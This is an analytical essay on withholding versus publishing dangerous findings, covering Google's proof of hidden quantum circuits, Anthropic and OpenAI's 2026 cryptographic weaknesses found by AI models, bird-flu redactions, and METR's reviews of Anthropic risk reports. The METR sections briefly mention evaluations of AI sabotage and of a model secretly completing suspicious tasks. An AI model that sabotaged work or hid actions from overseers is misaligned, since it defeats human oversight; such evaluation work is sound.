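Schrottenloher uncovered the secret, and he needed no publicity to interest him in the problem. He had already helped design the circuit with the lowest published qubit count, and would surely have read any Google paper on the subject. The contest did attract many people to a subject that only individuals and small teams had worked on before, but these newcomers made their largest gains after his paper had made the key idea easy to use.

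Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, co-wrote both Google's paper and the paper on the contest, and Gidney and another Google researcher reviewed drafts of the contest paper, so the contest wasn't simply a reaction by outsiders. People who hold or build cryptocurrencies have good reason to want an accurate estimate of the resources an attack would need. Some of them might have organised a contest even if Google had published everything, and the contestants could then have started from Google's circuits instead of a baseline that scored more than three times worse.

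It is also unclear whether withholding the circuits brought the result more press coverage. On the same day as Google's announcement, another team openly published a paper estimating that a quantum computer with as few as 10,000 physical qubits could run Shor's algorithm. Aaronson called the two papers "bombshells" and said that journalists were hounding him for comment. Both papers suggested that bitcoin might be in danger sooner than people had thought, which would have been news even if Google had published its circuits. The proof did give reporters something extra to write about, and *Scientific American* devoted an article to it almost six months later.

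The announcement clearly drew more people to the problem than silence would have, but it is much less certain that it drew more than open publication would have.

#### Knowing that a solution exists

Gidney also objects that people can sometimes solve a problem just because they know it has a solution. He cites the mathematician George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. That story is about confidence, since Dantzig assumed without evidence that the problems had solutions. Other students may have made the same mistake and failed, but people wouldn't repeat their stories.

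A reader of Aaronson's blog offered a closer parallel. The reader recalled that in 2017 researchers announced an attack on a conventional cryptosystem without giving the details, and that someone else worked out the attack within a week.

Google's rivals learned from the published numbers that a solution existed, and they could also rule out some approaches. Ryan worked out that earlier quantum versions of one standard method would need about 512 extra qubits, too many to fit within Google's limit. Anyone using that method would have to find a way to avoid needing those qubits. Ryan could now see where the difficulty lay, though not what Google had done.

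The timing seems to support Gidney less strongly than it first appears to. No rival published a match during the ten months or so when Google said nothing about the circuits, and one appeared two months after the announcement. But for roughly the first half of the silent period, outsiders didn't have the key idea, because Google had not yet published the paper that contained it. It is fairer to compare the four or five months when the idea was public but outsiders didn't know about the circuits with the two months when they knew about both.

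If the announcement had made no difference, and someone was equally likely to make the connection at any point in those six or seven months, there would still have been about a 30% chance of it happening in the last two. This one case therefore can't settle whether the announcement made a difference.

Schrottenloher's paper is better evidence. He measured his circuits against Google's, used the overall structure Google had disclosed, and presented the work as an open counterpart to a hidden result. The announcement almost certainly affected what he worked on that spring. But he was already working on quantum attacks on elliptic curves, so it probably didn't lead him to a problem he would otherwise have ignored. A Chinese team was working on them too, and released its own space-saving method within days of Google's announcement, too soon to have been a response.

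Knowing that Google's circuits existed therefore probably helped Schrottenloher match them sooner, perhaps by several months, but the match also needed Google's earlier paper and Schrottenloher's years of experience. A developer whose result depended on an idea it had never published might have kept the secret for much longer.

#### Pressure on the holder

Gidney's last objection is that a zero-knowledge proof could expose whoever publishes it to rubber-hose cryptanalysis, cryptographers' term for beating someone until they reveal a secret. The proof hides the solution but shows who has it, and unlike an unproven claim, it assures an attacker that the secret is real. If quantum computers that could break cryptography already existed, Gidney writes, it would be "idiotic" to prove that you alone knew how to carry out the attack with far fewer resources.

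He doesn't report any threats against Google's team, and in 2026 there was little reason to make them. The circuits were useless without a machine to run them on, and after 1 June anyone could download circuits that were just as good. The objection would matter more for a result that people could exploit immediately. It also applies to any credible announcement by a developer that identifies itself, with or without a proof.

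### How long the secret would have had to last

Software companies can often fix a flaw within a few months, so researchers need to keep it secret only until then. Replacing elliptic-curve cryptography will take years. Google aims to finish in its own systems by 2029, and the American standards agency NIST has proposed phasing out the vulnerable methods after 2030 and disallowing them after 2035. Secrecy would have had to last three to nine years to protect everyone during the change.

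Some bitcoin will stay vulnerable even then. Babbush and colleagues estimate that an old type of address holds more than 1.7 million bitcoin. Many of the owners are dead or have lost their keys, and nobody else can move the coins to a safer address. Withholding the circuits could therefore only have delayed the theft of those coins.

Google would have had to hold back more than the circuits to keep the secret for years. Gidney calls secrets "contagious" because keeping one means keeping others. Many quantum algorithms use the same additions and multiplications, so an improvement to one algorithm usually improves the rest. Google would also have had to withhold its October paper, even though it was about an algorithm for other purposes, and any later work that used the same methods. Researchers elsewhere would have had to do the same.

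Babbush and Neven hoped that other researchers would follow Google's example, but Schrottenloher and the contestants did not. Drake expected more people to do so. In *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits “private”*, realmscape quotes him as saying that people should now assume "state-of-the-art algorithms will be censored", whether for moral or commercial reasons or under pressure from governments. He said a sudden lack of academic papers would be a sign of this censorship. The circuits published since March show that many researchers still prefer openness, but they don't show how many have stopped publishing, because researchers who withhold results silently leave few traces other than missing papers.

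By publishing the proof instead of the circuits, Google kept the circuits from the public for two months, at a time when nobody had a machine that could run them. Defenders got the resource estimates in March, as they would have if Google had published the circuits, but they had to wait for a circuit they could examine themselves. Ivezic argues that Schrottenloher gave them what they had needed from Google in the first place.

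## What followed when AI labs held back cryptographic weaknesses in 2026?

Rumours that AI had broken the internet's encryption spread in late November 2026. More than a week later, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had been testing unreleased models and had found weaknesses in cryptography that people use now. They said they would not publish their methods. By then bitcoin had fallen by more than a quarter, and US agencies had issued two statements that seemed to contradict each other. Much of the alarm therefore came from leaks and the government's warning, before the companies had said anything publicly. Nobody had publicly reproduced the findings by 6 December, but one day is too short to show whether the announcement will help rivals.

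### From private talks to a joint statement

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The talks stayed secret for months.

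VandeHei doesn't name his sources for this account or say how long the companies had held the particular weaknesses they later announced. The companies said only that they found them "in recent months", and they may have told officials about their general progress first.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer | AI companies begin private talks with the US government |
| 28 July | Anthropic publishes a weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme not yet in use |
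| October | Outsiders notice that OpenAI's published mathematics includes no cryptography |
| 16 November | Anthropic shows experts at MIT a different result, about lattice cryptography |
| Around 25 November | Scott Aaronson says AI companies almost certainly hold unpublished results, and rumours spread |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes the lattice result |
| 2 December | The NSA issues its warning |
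| 3 December | The *Financial Times* links the warning to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 5 December | The two companies confirm this in a joint statement |
| 6 December | Axios reports the private talks |

On 2 December, the NSA warned the owners of national security systems, the government's most sensitive networks, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on mathematical problems that researchers expect to be hard even for quantum computers. The NSA's existing plan for the move already had a deadline of 1 January, as Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. The agency newly disclosed that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national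 security systems*, reports that it also gave two more familiar reasons for urgency. Adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and some equipment on sale today might be impossible to secure in future.

The NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a significant threat. On the same day, it joined two other federal bodies in a calmer statement that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) also notes the contrast, and Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The agencies did not explain the difference, but both statements can be true, because a discovery can endanger state secrets that must be protected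 for decades without putting bank accounts at immediate risk.

Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the call for faster change that night. The *Financial Times* reported the next day that Anthropic and OpenAI had made the discoveries, and both companies confirmed this two days later (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

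In their joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, but said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected and that the public faced no immediate threat. They had consulted officials closely about what to disclose and when. The companies evidently still did not control the timing, since VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than they had expected.

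*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the announcement of 5 December as part of a joint effort with the White House to calm people after a chaotic week. The title comes from a US official, who added that nobody needed to hoard food. By then, the NSA had revealed that the discoveries existed and a newspaper had named the discoverers, so the companies could no longer choose silence. The effect of their statement has to be judged against those earlier disclosures.

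### What outsiders inferred from silence

In October OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results that it said an internal model had produced. The release worried some of the world's leading cryptographers, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*. On 22 October Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, asked why OpenAI's list of 376 papers included no cryptography, repeating a question from a post on the blog of Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who had discussed Google's circuits that spring. According to the post, AI companies had quietly begun to test whether their newest models could break important cryptographic protocols.

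People could draw this inference only because OpenAI had published 376 papers, enough to give readers some idea of what an unfiltered list would contain. Anthropic had also shown in July that one of its models could find new attacks on cryptographic algorithms, which made it harder to believe that OpenAI's model had failed at cryptography.

There were still innocent explanations. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, treated the gap as evidence, but not proof, that companies were hiding something. Cook reasoned that proving a theorem mathematicians already believe does not endanger encryption, whereas a new attack requires a new idea. A model could therefore be very good at settling old conjectures and still find no attacks. OpenAI might also have removed cryptography as a routine precaution, and its list would have looked the same even if it had found nothing important. Because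 the companies won't give dates, we can't be sure that OpenAI had found the weaknesses by the time it published the list.

Outsiders also had hints from people who knew more. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* mentions vague social media posts by employees, researchers who claimed to have seen the findings, and alarmed talk among cryptographers. In late November Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain", from several reliable sources, that AI companies were withholding one or more major cryptographic findings. In Aaronson (2026), *Now It Can Be Told*, he explained that he had refused to lie when readers of his blog asked him directly. A company that shares a secret with many outsiders needs all of them to deny knowing it, or at least to avoid the question.

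Another expert, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, unintentionally helped reveal the title of Anthropic's unpublished paper on its lattice result. He was one of many people who knew about the result, and he posted a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the title. Once the title became public, anyone could recalculate the hash and confirm that he had known it. A hash can't be reversed to recover the title, but anyone can guess titles and check whether their hashes match. Michael DeBono used two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to generate plausible titles until one matched.

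After 2 December, people could also interpret official advice. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who used what the NSA wanted people to replace and what it left alone to infer which systems the discoveries affected. He also inferred the general nature of the discoveries from something officials had not mentioned. The companies have neither confirmed nor denied these conclusions.

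Officials can't easily avoid giving such clues. A useful warning tells people what to stop using and what they can keep, and each thing they can keep narrows the search for the flaw. An agency could conceal more by telling everyone to replace everything, but few organisations could act on that.

### How "weakness" became "cracked"

The rumours soon went beyond what Aaronson had said. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) reported that he had said OpenAI or Anthropic might have found a fast way for ordinary computers to factor large numbers, which would undermine the widely used RSA cryptosystem. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation of this as of 25 November. Two days later, EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026) reported that he rejected the rumour of a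 practical method but still thought companies might hold results that could affect current standards.

*Cryptopocalypse* (Recht, 2026) describes how the rumour kept spreading over the following weekend despite the corrections. On Friday 27 November, someone tweeted that an AI company had cracked a standard form of RSA. On Saturday, *The Guardian* reported that experts believed AI companies were holding revelations that could cause "global chaos", and on Sunday Elon Musk endorsed the RSA claim. Caputo and colleagues describe a separate rumour that AI models were close to solving P versus NP, a 55-year-old mathematical problem with large implications for encryption.

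People also looked for the source of the rumour in the wrong place. BigGo Finance reports that they identified six AI-generated papers from Google Research as a likely origin. Charles Guillemet, the chief technology officer of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, pointed out that the papers only proved how long an existing factoring method takes, without assumptions that earlier analyses had needed, and did not make factoring any faster.

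Aaronson's general claim held up, but the more dramatic versions of it did not. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi 2026), a review published on 5 December, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that much of the early talk misread Aaronson and that, as far as outsiders can tell, nobody has "cracked" encryption. VandeHei's account matches his. A weakness means an attack takes less work than cryptographers had thought, but the system is cracked only when somebody can do the remaining work.

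| What people inferred | Main basis | What was known by 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies held unpublished cryptographic results | The gap in OpenAI's list, hints and Aaronson's sources | Correct |
| A company had cracked encryption in use today | Exaggerated versions of Aaronson's remarks | No evidence for it, and Axios reported that it had not happened |
| The rumours came from Google's factoring papers | The papers were about a related subject | Aaronson's sources were talking about other companies |
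| Anthropic's lattice result was the whole secret | Anthropic published it just after the rumours peaked | Wrong |

Outsiders were thus much better at detecting that a secret existed than at identifying it. This is roughly what one would expect, since they had little evidence beyond a gap in a list and the nervousness of some experts.

### The fall in bitcoin

Reports about bitcoin's price appear to conflict mostly because they cover different days. Caputo and colleagues wrote on 5 December that bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies had plunged in recent days, while shares in cybersecurity companies had soared. The Rupture Brief reported that bitcoin rose that day after the joint statement, from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, but lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

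The page for CoinLab's *Aaronson says AI labs likely hold cryptography breakthroughs* (2026) showed a bitcoin price of about $60,750 on or around 29 November. If that date is right, bitcoin fell by roughly 29% in the six days before the joint statement, then rose by about 3% for a few hours. Most of the fall would have come after the weekend of rumours, around the time of the lattice papers and the NSA's warning. Investors may have taken the government more seriously than anonymous tweets. But the date is approximate, and bitcoin can fall sharply for many reasons, so we can't attribute the whole drop to cryptography.

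The warning may have prompted some owners to protect their coins, as a warning is supposed to do. Tsai quotes a CoinDesk report that four bitcoin wallets, inactive since the network's first year, each moved 50 bitcoin to newer, safer kinds of address on 3 December, hours after the warning. All four could belong to one person, and the timing doesn't prove why the coins moved.

### The companies' case for warning without details

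Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Organisations can't patch a flaw in an algorithm's mathematics, so they have to replace the algorithm, which takes years. According to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), American and British authorities aim to complete the switch to quantum-resistant encryption by the start of 2031. The two companies have brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, and will finish their critical systems sooner.

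Defenders can also do a lot without knowing the details, because a replacement already exists. NIST has published post-quantum standards that the companies say do not share the weaknesses, so a bank can start changing its systems without knowing how anyone would attack the old ones. With a software flaw, defenders often need to know what is wrong before they can fix it. The secrecy still makes it harder for an organisation that can't replace everything at once to decide what to replace first, and by when.

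Keeping the method secret may also protect messages that adversaries have already collected. Senders can't re-encrypt those copies with newer cryptography, so they stay private only as long as nobody who holds them has a practical attack.

The companies also expect other people to make similar discoveries. They point out that other countries have laboratories too, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from pursuing theirs. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which supports this view. The HAWK case supports it too. Birch reports that Anthropic's model, working largely alone, took about 60 hours to find a flaw that two years of expert review had missed. He puts the computing cost at about $100,000, presumably for the discovery, since running the attack on the smallest test version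 takes only a few hours on one server.

However, this argument supports the warning better than it supports the secrecy. Keeping the method secret achieves little if rivals will have the same findings in a month, and the warning is less urgent if they would need ten years. The companies' policy makes most sense if rivals are perhaps one to four years behind, which would give many organisations time to change their systems before anyone else could exploit the weaknesses. The companies have published nothing that would let outsiders estimate how far behind rivals are.

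Unlike Google, the companies gave no proof, so people have had to rely on officials. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the *Financial Times* that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and posed no immediate threat. But the NSA had briefed the British agency, and Whitehouse's remarks don't show whether British experts had checked the result themselves. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, said that his company had also received a briefing and that the matter was urgent.

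The companies decided to speed up their own change despite the money and effort it takes, which is further evidence that they believe what they say. Few people accused them of inventing the findings for publicity, an accusation many researchers had made against OpenAI over GPT-2. Recht did accuse Anthropic of a "scare campaign", but that was over the lattice papers, before the NSA's warning.

### What a warning gives away

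The strongest worry about announcing the weaknesses is that rivals learn where to look. Caputo and colleagues ask how to warn the public without causing panic or helping adversaries. Gidney's objection, that an announcement reveals a solution exists, also applies here.

Readers of the joint statement learn that AI companies found the weaknesses while testing their latest models, that the weaknesses are mathematical rather than programming errors, and that they affect some cryptography now in use but not the new standards. Unlike Google's rivals, these readers have no numerical target and no quick way to check an answer.

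Much of this was also public before 5 December, so the announcements mainly added certainty. Anthropic had shown in July that AI could find mathematical flaws in cryptographic algorithms, people had speculated since October, and the NSA had confirmed the essential point on 2 December. A government with its own codebreakers and access to good AI models would probably have been searching already.

Certainty could still matter to a group deciding how much to spend, especially since VandeHei reports that the companies thought they might be able to break encryption with enough computing power. Axios disclosed that detail, not the companies, so rivals could learn more than the companies' careful wording revealed. American intelligence officials also worried that China might steal the work instead of repeating it.

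The companies say they have restricted access to the findings and are strengthening safeguards so that their models won't help people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These measures should hinder outsiders who depend on those models, but they won't stop a rival that has trained its own.

### Did the secrecy cause the rumours?

Recht and Aaronson both think Anthropic should have released its lattice result sooner, though they disagree about how important it is. Lattice problems are the mathematical basis of the main post-quantum standards. Anthropic's model had found a theoretical attack that would require a quantum computer and would be impractical even with one. Aaronson called the result a huge development in the study of codebreaking. Recht called it a "total nothing result", because quantum computers able to run the attack don't exist.

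Recht says that Anthropic presented the result to cryptographers and people from the cryptocurrency business at MIT on 16 November, then let rumours grow for two weeks. He thinks there was "absolutely no need to embargo" the papers and that nothing would have happened if the company had simply posted them. Aaronson wrote that he didn't understand why Anthropic had not published once the rumours began, since there was no imminent danger.

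They have a good case about these papers. Two weeks isn't long for outside experts to check a surprising proof, and it was reasonable to give them that time. But after 25 November the secrecy protected nobody from a practical attack, while people who knew only that Anthropic had found something were imagining much worse. Publishing would have let cryptographers explain the result's limits, as they did within hours of its release.

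Recht goes too far in claiming that nothing would have happened. Even an impractical attack on the standards that the whole industry is adopting would have made news. Publishing the papers also could not have ended the rumours, because the companies were holding back the weaknesses in current cryptography too. Aaronson allowed for this on 30 November, when he wrote that he had no specific information about imminent dangers, only many rumours that he could neither trace nor entirely dismiss.

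Recht was less cautious. On 1 December he treated the lattice papers as the "bombshell" behind the rumours and argued that there had been nothing to fear. The NSA issued its warning the next day. Others probably made the same mistake. When a developer publishes a harmless result while holding back a more serious one, outsiders who have been waiting for a secret may think they have now seen it. Both the joint statement and news reports had to explain that the new findings were unrelated to the lattice papers.

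### HAWK and the case for publishing

Anthropic had no need for this kind of secrecy when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* in July 2026. The paper describes two attacks that Anthropic's researchers found using the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was designed to resist quantum computers and that NIST was evaluating. Digital signatures are used to check that a message or website comes from whoever it appears to come from. The other attack applies to a cut-down version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Anthropic said that neither attack affected any system in use.

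According to Birch, the attack roughly halves HAWK's effective key strength. Publication worked well because it let HAWK's designers, who knew the scheme best, confirm the attack and withdraw HAWK from NIST's process before anyone depended on it. Attackers gained nothing they could use, because HAWK was not protecting any messages or accounts.

Nobody can withdraw cryptography that way once it runs in billions of devices. That difference is enough to explain why Anthropic published one weakness and withheld another, even if it hadn't become more secretive in the meantime. The lattice result was a harder case because people were already adopting the standards it concerned, but nobody could carry out the attack. Anthropic published it after a short delay.

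We can't infer from HAWK how much attention the December findings would have attracted if the companies had published them in full, because nobody used HAWK and a flaw in it was unlikely to frighten investors. A full description of how to attack cryptography in current use would have been front-page news and could have had much worse consequences.

### What nobody outside knows yet

The two companies have not said how serious the weaknesses are or whether they found the same ones. If they did, other groups with similar models will probably find them too. If they found different ones, there may be many more that nobody has found.

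No outside group had publicly claimed to have replicated the findings by 6 December. It was too early to conclude much from this, since Google's circuits took two months to match with far better clues. Continued silence may also be hard to interpret. Someone who reproduces an attack on cryptography in current use will have stronger reasons to keep quiet than Schrottenloher, who published circuits that nobody could use yet. They may want to protect the public or to read other people's messages. A long period without a published match could therefore mean either that the secret has held or that several governments have it.

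It is also unknown whether the announcement has led more people to search for weaknesses, and the withheld dates will make that hard to establish. If a rival announces a similar discovery next year, outsiders will know when the search became public but not when Anthropic and OpenAI succeeded, so it will be hard to compare how long the rival took with how long the companies took.

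## How does the press cover findings published with parts removed?

Reporters mostly write about the finding and mention the missing parts later in the article, if at all. Redaction itself made news in 2011, when a US government panel asked two journals to cut details from papers on bird flu, and again in November 2026, after Anthropic removed much of the key evidence from an outside assessment of its research. Many other redactions seem to have gone almost unnoticed. Nobody appears to have counted the coverage systematically, but the pattern suggests that cutting a passage isn't enough to make people want to read it.

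### Bird flu, 2011 and 2012

In late 2011, *Science* and *Nature* were each considering a paper that described forms of the H5N1 bird-flu virus that spread more easily. One was by Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in the United States. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research that people could misuse, recommended that the journals print the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board had never made such a recommendation before and had no power to enforce it.

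The board's advice became public on 20 December, and much of the coverage was about secrecy. Scientific American ran the headline *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, though the article also quoted the board's chair, Paul Keim, describing the worst cases as "just enormous". National Geographic published *Should the new flu stay secret?*, a title that continued with a question about whether secrecy kills.

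The press had reported Fouchier's H5N1 results before anyone asked for cuts. He had described them at a conference in September and then talked to journalists, according to a statement from the editor of *Science* in Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish*. An online timeline, Tiki-Toki's *H5N1*, dates widely read reports in *New Scientist* and *ScienceInsider* to 21–23 November, a week before the board first contacted *Science*. The request therefore gave reporters a second story about research that was already news. Without article counts from before and after 20 December, we can't say how much coverage it added.

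Official bodies also kept the dispute going. *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2013) lists four statements between 20 December and 31 January from the US National Institutes of Health, the World Health Organization and the board.

CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* reports that the team behind the *Science* paper submitted a revised version even though it disagreed with the recommendation. National Geographic quoted the virologist Vincent Racaniello as saying that, unlike plans for a nuclear weapon, the finding enabled nothing except more experiments, and that unknown scientists with a fresh view often do the best ones. Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* explains that the board feared publishing the details would lead more laboratories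 to work on the viruses and make an accidental release more likely. Racaniello and the board thus both expected full publication to attract more researchers than a redacted version would, which is the opposite of a Streisand effect.

On 30 March 2012 the board changed its mind and recommended publishing both papers. *Nature* published Kawaoka's in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The blog emptywheel noted that *Science* had taken the unusual step of giving a whole issue to H5N1 and opening it to non-subscribers.

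That free issue is the best evidence of a Streisand effect in this case. Without the dispute, the journal would probably have treated the paper like any other important flu study, and fewer people could have read it. But most specialists able to repeat the work would have had access anyway, and the dispute delayed the release of the details by several months. A frightening virus also makes news without censorship. In 2005, newspapers widely covered the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic flu virus, research that the same board had supported publishing in full.

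### A list of molecules that nobody printed

In March 2022 Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published a short comment, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Drug-discovery models normally steer away from toxic molecules. For a Swiss security conference, they tested what would happen if someone steered a model towards toxic molecules, and it proposed 40,000 candidates in six hours. The comment's summary, which appears in slides by Ekins, says that a thought experiment had become "a computational proof".

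The authors described the experiment in general terms but did not publish the new molecules. They said they could easily erase the molecules, but not the knowledge of how to recreate them. They were warning other chemists about a danger in tools the field already used, and readers could understand the warning without seeing the molecules themselves.

The Verge's headline gave both the number of compounds and the time taken to generate them, as did the title of Suuberg's (2022) blog post, *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use*. Suuberg, who had come across the work on social media, wrote about how drug-discovery software could be used for harm rather than about the authors' decision to withhold the molecules.

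No government seems to have asked for the omissions, so reporters had no dispute to cover. Ekins has since presented the work at the National Academies, which advise the US government, but he was invited there to explain the risk, and publication was not in dispute. The comparison with bird flu is imperfect because a virus that could start a pandemic is scarier than a list of untested molecules. Still, both teams did alarming work and left out something dangerous, and the omission became a major story only in the bird flu case, where an official body had asked for it.

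### Redactions in AI risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports on how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, sees fuller versions and publishes reviews, in which it usually says whether Anthropic removed anything. These reviews are a useful sample of redactions because they include cases that nobody complained about as well as those that caused trouble. This partly avoids the selection problem that makes famous cases of censorship misleading.

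| METR's publication | Subject | Redactions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Accurately marked and, on balance, justified |
| March 2026 | Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Five passages, with little influence on METR's conclusions |
| 2026, covering February and March | Risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | None important to the conclusions, except where METR says so |
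| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report | None in METR's review |
| 5 November 2026 | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes a routine case of redaction. Anthropic marked each of the five redacted passages with a footnote giving its reason, which was intellectual property for four of them and public safety for the other. METR, which had read the originals, had minor objections to the labels. It said one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and it would have added "operational security" to the public safety label. It also thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. But it concluded that publishing any of the five would not have significantly improved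 the public's understanding of the risk.

These redactions seem to have passed without comment. The news aggregator PulseAugur lists only two items about the March review, both written by METR. An aggregator can easily miss articles, so this is weak evidence, but a dispute over the five passages would probably have produced more coverage. The review's main finding, that the risk was "very low but not negligible", was also reassuring, so reporters would have had little reason to cover it even if Anthropic had removed nothing.

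Much of what the public can't see isn't marked as redacted. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions in private, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic should have published each answer. In one answer, Anthropic said that its tests of whether the model could secretly complete suspicious tasks had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. The public knows this only because METR included it in its review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, had no specific redactions to assess but still relied on unpublished evidence.

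METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers four companies and flags redacted information only where it mattered to the conclusions. METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review or cut any part of it, and did neither. A company's power to redact is therefore weak evidence of how much it will remove.

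Readers sometimes worry more about unmarked omissions than about marked redactions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's redacted 186-page August report. He wrote mainly about its contents, some of which alarmed him, and thought better of Anthropic for disclosing them, provided it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". A marked redaction may reassure such a reader because it suggests that the company points out what it removes.

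### "Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted"

METR's November assessment had a much more dramatic finding. METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI itself accounted for most of the increase.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic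 wanted to protect.

The coverage ranged from articles that led with the finding to articles that led with the missing evidence:

- Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, gave the finding in its headline and summary and mentioned the redactions in neither.
- Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, listed them among the study's limitations, along with the wide range of possible estimates.
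- Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) put both in its headline, the faster progress first and the restricted evidence second.
- Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complained that the public "got the verdict without the evidence".

The four articles suggest a pattern, though they are too few to establish proportions. The news agency reported the result, while the smaller publications wrote more about what was missing. Mowshowitz (2026), whose readers follow AI closely, covered both in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He began with the finding and its implications for recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, then discussed the redactions at length. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all.

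The redactions also affected how Mowshowitz read the remaining evidence. He took METR to be implying that it had a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That may be right, but METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. People who can't see the evidence may assume that it all supports the same conclusion, much as outsiders imagined that Anthropic's unpublished cryptography was worse than it was.

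Brinsa focused on a difference between two versions of Anthropic's August risk report more than on the speedup itself. In the public version, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but said it had not yet reached a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

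The difference mattered because Anthropic used the pace of research as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in that review. Readers presumably know about the private wording, the detail that most bothered Brinsa, because Anthropic chose not to remove it.

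### Parliament asks for the missing parts

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the complete METR report. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne gave the company a week to provide it or justify each redaction.

Anthropic refused on 4 December. In the reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland repeated the commercial reason Anthropic had given in November. White accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

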